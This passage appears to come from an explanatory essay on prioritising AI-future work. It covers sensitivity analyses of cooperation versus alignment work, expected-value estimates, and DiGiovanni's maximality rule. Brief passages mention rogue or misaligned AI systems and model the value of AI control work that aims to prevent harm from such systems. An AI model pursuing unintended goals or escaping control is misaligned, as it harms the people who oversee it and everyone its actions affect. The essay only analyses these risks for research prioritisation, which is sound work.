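Soto tried to compare cooperation work with alignment work, and ran sensitivity analyses on models more complex than the two-outcome model, varying the inputs to see how much the conclusion changed. Soto reports that cooperation work is competitive with alignment work as long as the inputs have "a minimally wide distribution", meaning that the modeller allows for a fair amount of uncertainty.

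Wide uncertainty could cause this by giving more weight to disasters. In the worked comparison, making a misaligned system cooperative was worth 5.25 and alignment was worth 4.0, with a worst case of −50. Suppose the modeller instead thinks that worst cases of −10, −50 and −1,000 are equally likely. The average gap between the best and worst cases is then about 453 instead of 150, so cooperativeness is worth about 15.9, while alignment stays at 4.0 if nothing else changes. The middle estimate is still −50, but the one-in-three chance of −1,000 accounts for most of the average.

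Strong opinions can overturn the finding. Soto's example is the view of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who expect training to produce powerful AI systems with goals far from what anybody intended. Soto doesn't spell out how this view changes the ranking. In the simple model, lowering the chance that a system shares our values from 30 to 1 per cent cuts the value of making aligned systems cooperative from 2.25 to 0.075, and raises the value for misaligned systems from 5.25 to 7.4. But somebody who holds this view may also think that we can't make a misaligned system cooperative, in which case neither kind of cooperation work looks promising.

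Soto published a basic model that readers can run themselves, but described the fuller versions as less polished and offered to discuss them with anyone interested. Nobody outside the project can therefore check which assumptions matter most, and the finding that cooperation work is competitive is one researcher's report of results that others haven't been able to examine.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

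More recent work estimates related quantities. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), MacAskill puts the expected value of the future at 5 to 10 per cent of the best achievable, provided humanity survives. He thinks the most likely route to a near-best future is for some people to arrive at good values and then trade with everyone else. He says this route is enough to raise the expected value comfortably above 1 per cent, but only if we set aside the risk of suffering on a vast scale, which he calls "a big caveat".

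MacAskill doesn't estimate how much of the total depends on successful bargaining, and we can't work it out from the total alone. Suppose the future is worth 7.5. With a settlement rate of 0.5, the two-outcome formula gives that result for a best case of 20 and a worst case of −5, but also for a best case of 100 and a worst case of −85. Raising the settlement rate by one percentage point adds 0.25 in the first example and 1.85 in the second.

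Forethought's 2026 work on moral public goods includes a model that isolates the effect of coordination. Ten billion people share $100 trillion, which they can spend on basic needs, on simulations of themselves, or on a good that everyone values a little. Without coordination, they spend $4 trillion on basic needs, $96 trillion on simulations and nothing on the shared good. If they coordinate, they spend $1 trillion on basic needs and $99 trillion on the shared good. Under the model's utility function, this nearly doubles each person's utility, from 260 to 505.

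However, each person in this model values a dollar spent on simulations 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. With fewer than 5 billion people, nobody would gain by switching, so coordination would have no value. Forethought chose the numbers only as an illustration and is very unsure what people will want in the distant future.

### The objection to single probabilities

All these estimates require someone to choose a number where there is little evidence. DiGiovanni argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) that such choices can be too arbitrary to guide a decision. His example is campaigning for a pause in AI development. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, or it might give an advantage to reckless developers who ignore it. Someone who has weighed the arguments may be unable to say which is more likely, yet not believe that the two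 are equally likely.

New evidence should affect these two states of mind differently. Suppose an open letter in favour of a pause grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. A person who thought the chances were exactly even should now lean slightly towards a pause. DiGiovanni thinks a person who had no idea should still have no idea, because the new evidence is so weak.

He suggests representing such beliefs by a set of probability distributions instead of one. Under what he calls the maximality rule, we should prefer one action to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. If neither action meets this test, we can choose between them for other reasons, such as a duty not to do harm.

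DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026) considers people who try to do the most good for everybody, everywhere. They don't know all the possible consequences of their actions, and can describe the ones they do know only roughly. DiGiovanni concludes that their goal alone therefore doesn't justify preferring any action over another.

Work on AI control aims to keep AI systems from doing harm whatever their goals. Suppose it makes a future shaped by a rogue AI 2 percentage points less likely and a future shaped by benevolent humans 1 point more likely. Of the remaining point, 0.9 goes to futures worth 0 and 0.1 to futures under malevolent humans, worth −0.2. If the rogue AI's future is worth 0.7 and the benevolent humans' future is worth 2, the work raises expected value by 0.0058. If the benevolent humans' future is worth only 0.2, the work lowers expected value by 0.0122.

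### The running example with ranges

We can test the two-outcome model in the same way. Let the settlement rate b be anything from 0.3 to 0.9 and the worst case anything from −10 to −1,000, with the best case fixed at 100. Expected utility is then:

| Settlement rate | Worst case −10 | Worst case −50 | Worst case −150 | Worst case −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 23 | −5 | −75 | −670 |
| 0.6 | 56 | 40 | 0 | −340 |
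| 0.9 | 89 | 85 | 75 | −10 |

Expected utility (U) could be anything from −670 to 89, and it depends more on the worst case than on the settlement rate. If we start from a rate of 0.6 and a worst case of −50, varying the rate moves U between −5 and 85, while varying the worst case moves it between −340 and 56. The worst case would matter less if we knew the rate was high. Varying it across its full range changes U by 99 at a rate of 0.9, compared with 693 at a rate of 0.3.

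Raising b by one percentage point still helps under every combination, with a gain of between 1.1 and 11. But a project might instead lower b by a point, a possibility that Tomasik's discount for backfiring allows for. Its value could then be anywhere from −11 to 11, so the maximality rule does not determine whether the project is worthwhile.

Now compare two projects. One raises b by 2 percentage points, and the other improves the values of some AI systems so that the best case rises from 100 to 104. If *W* is the size of the worst case, so that *W* is 50 when the worst case is −50, the first project is better when:

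2 + 0.02*W* > 4b

The first project is ahead by 20.8 if b is 0.3 and *W* is 1,000, but behind by 1.4 if b is 0.9 and *W* is 10. Under the maximality rule, neither project is better, even though the first is ahead under most combinations and can be ahead by far more than it can be behind.

### Can we still compare the projects?

In August 2026, Aldred and Tremlett reported in *Results* on a contest for essays challenging DiGiovanni's argument. One of the winners, Magnus Vinding, objected that the maximality rule lets a single distribution that ranks the options differently override all the others. He proposed measuring how strongly the ranges favour one option by dividing the difference between their midpoints by the sum of their half-widths.

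U runs from −648 to 91.2 with the first project and from −668.8 to 92.6 with the second. The midpoints differ by 9.7 and the half-widths add up to about 750, so the score is 0.013 in favour of raising b. But most of that width is uncertainty about how good the future is, which affects both projects alike. If we subtract one project's result from the other's for each combination of inputs before finding the range, the difference runs from −1.4 to 20.8. The midpoint is still 9.7, but the half-width falls to 11.1 and the score rises to 0.87. Clifton, one of the judges, preferred to develop the idea by comparing differences this way.

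The first prize went to Elliott Thornley, who argued that we can rule out some options even if we can't rank the rest. Suppose a third project raises b by 0.9 points and the best case by 1.8, because splitting the work between two aims wastes a tenth of it. Neither of the other projects beats it under every combination of b and *W*. But tossing a coin between those two has a higher expected utility whatever b and *W* are, so we should drop the third. Clifton liked the argument but thought it gave little support to the projects that remain, since a project that is best under one distribution may be terrible under another.

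The contest drew 76 essays. The judges, who included DiGiovanni, said their minds had "not been significantly changed" and withheld a further prize of up to $50,000.

Ranges are also partly arbitrary, as DiGiovanni admits, because someone has to choose their endpoints. In the example, if the mildest worst case were −100 instead of −10, raising b would be better under every combination and the maximality rule would recommend it. DiGiovanni answers that ranges still involve less arbitrary choice than single numbers. Clifton doubts that we can set the endpoints precisely enough even for Vinding's measure.

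Another reply to DiGiovanni is that our best guesses need only be slightly better than chance to be worth following. DiGiovanni answers that we have no direct evidence that our guesses about the whole future are even slightly better than chance. People tend to think of the possibilities that interest them, which may bias their guesses. He also doesn't think we can assume that the effects we haven't thought of cancel out, because each one we discover should change what we expect of the rest.

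A more modest case for explicit models is that they can be useful even if nobody trusts the final number. Tomasik thought a detailed estimate was useful for clarifying ideas and finding gaps in them. If two people disagree about which of the two projects is better, they can use the inequality to work out what to argue about. Somebody who thinks b is below 0.55 should choose to raise it whatever the worst case is within the range, while somebody who thinks b is 0.9 should do so only if the worst case is below −80. They can then look for evidence on how often bargaining fails and how much harm that does. But the inequality can't help them if they disagree about something the model leaves out, such as whether the first project would raise b at all.
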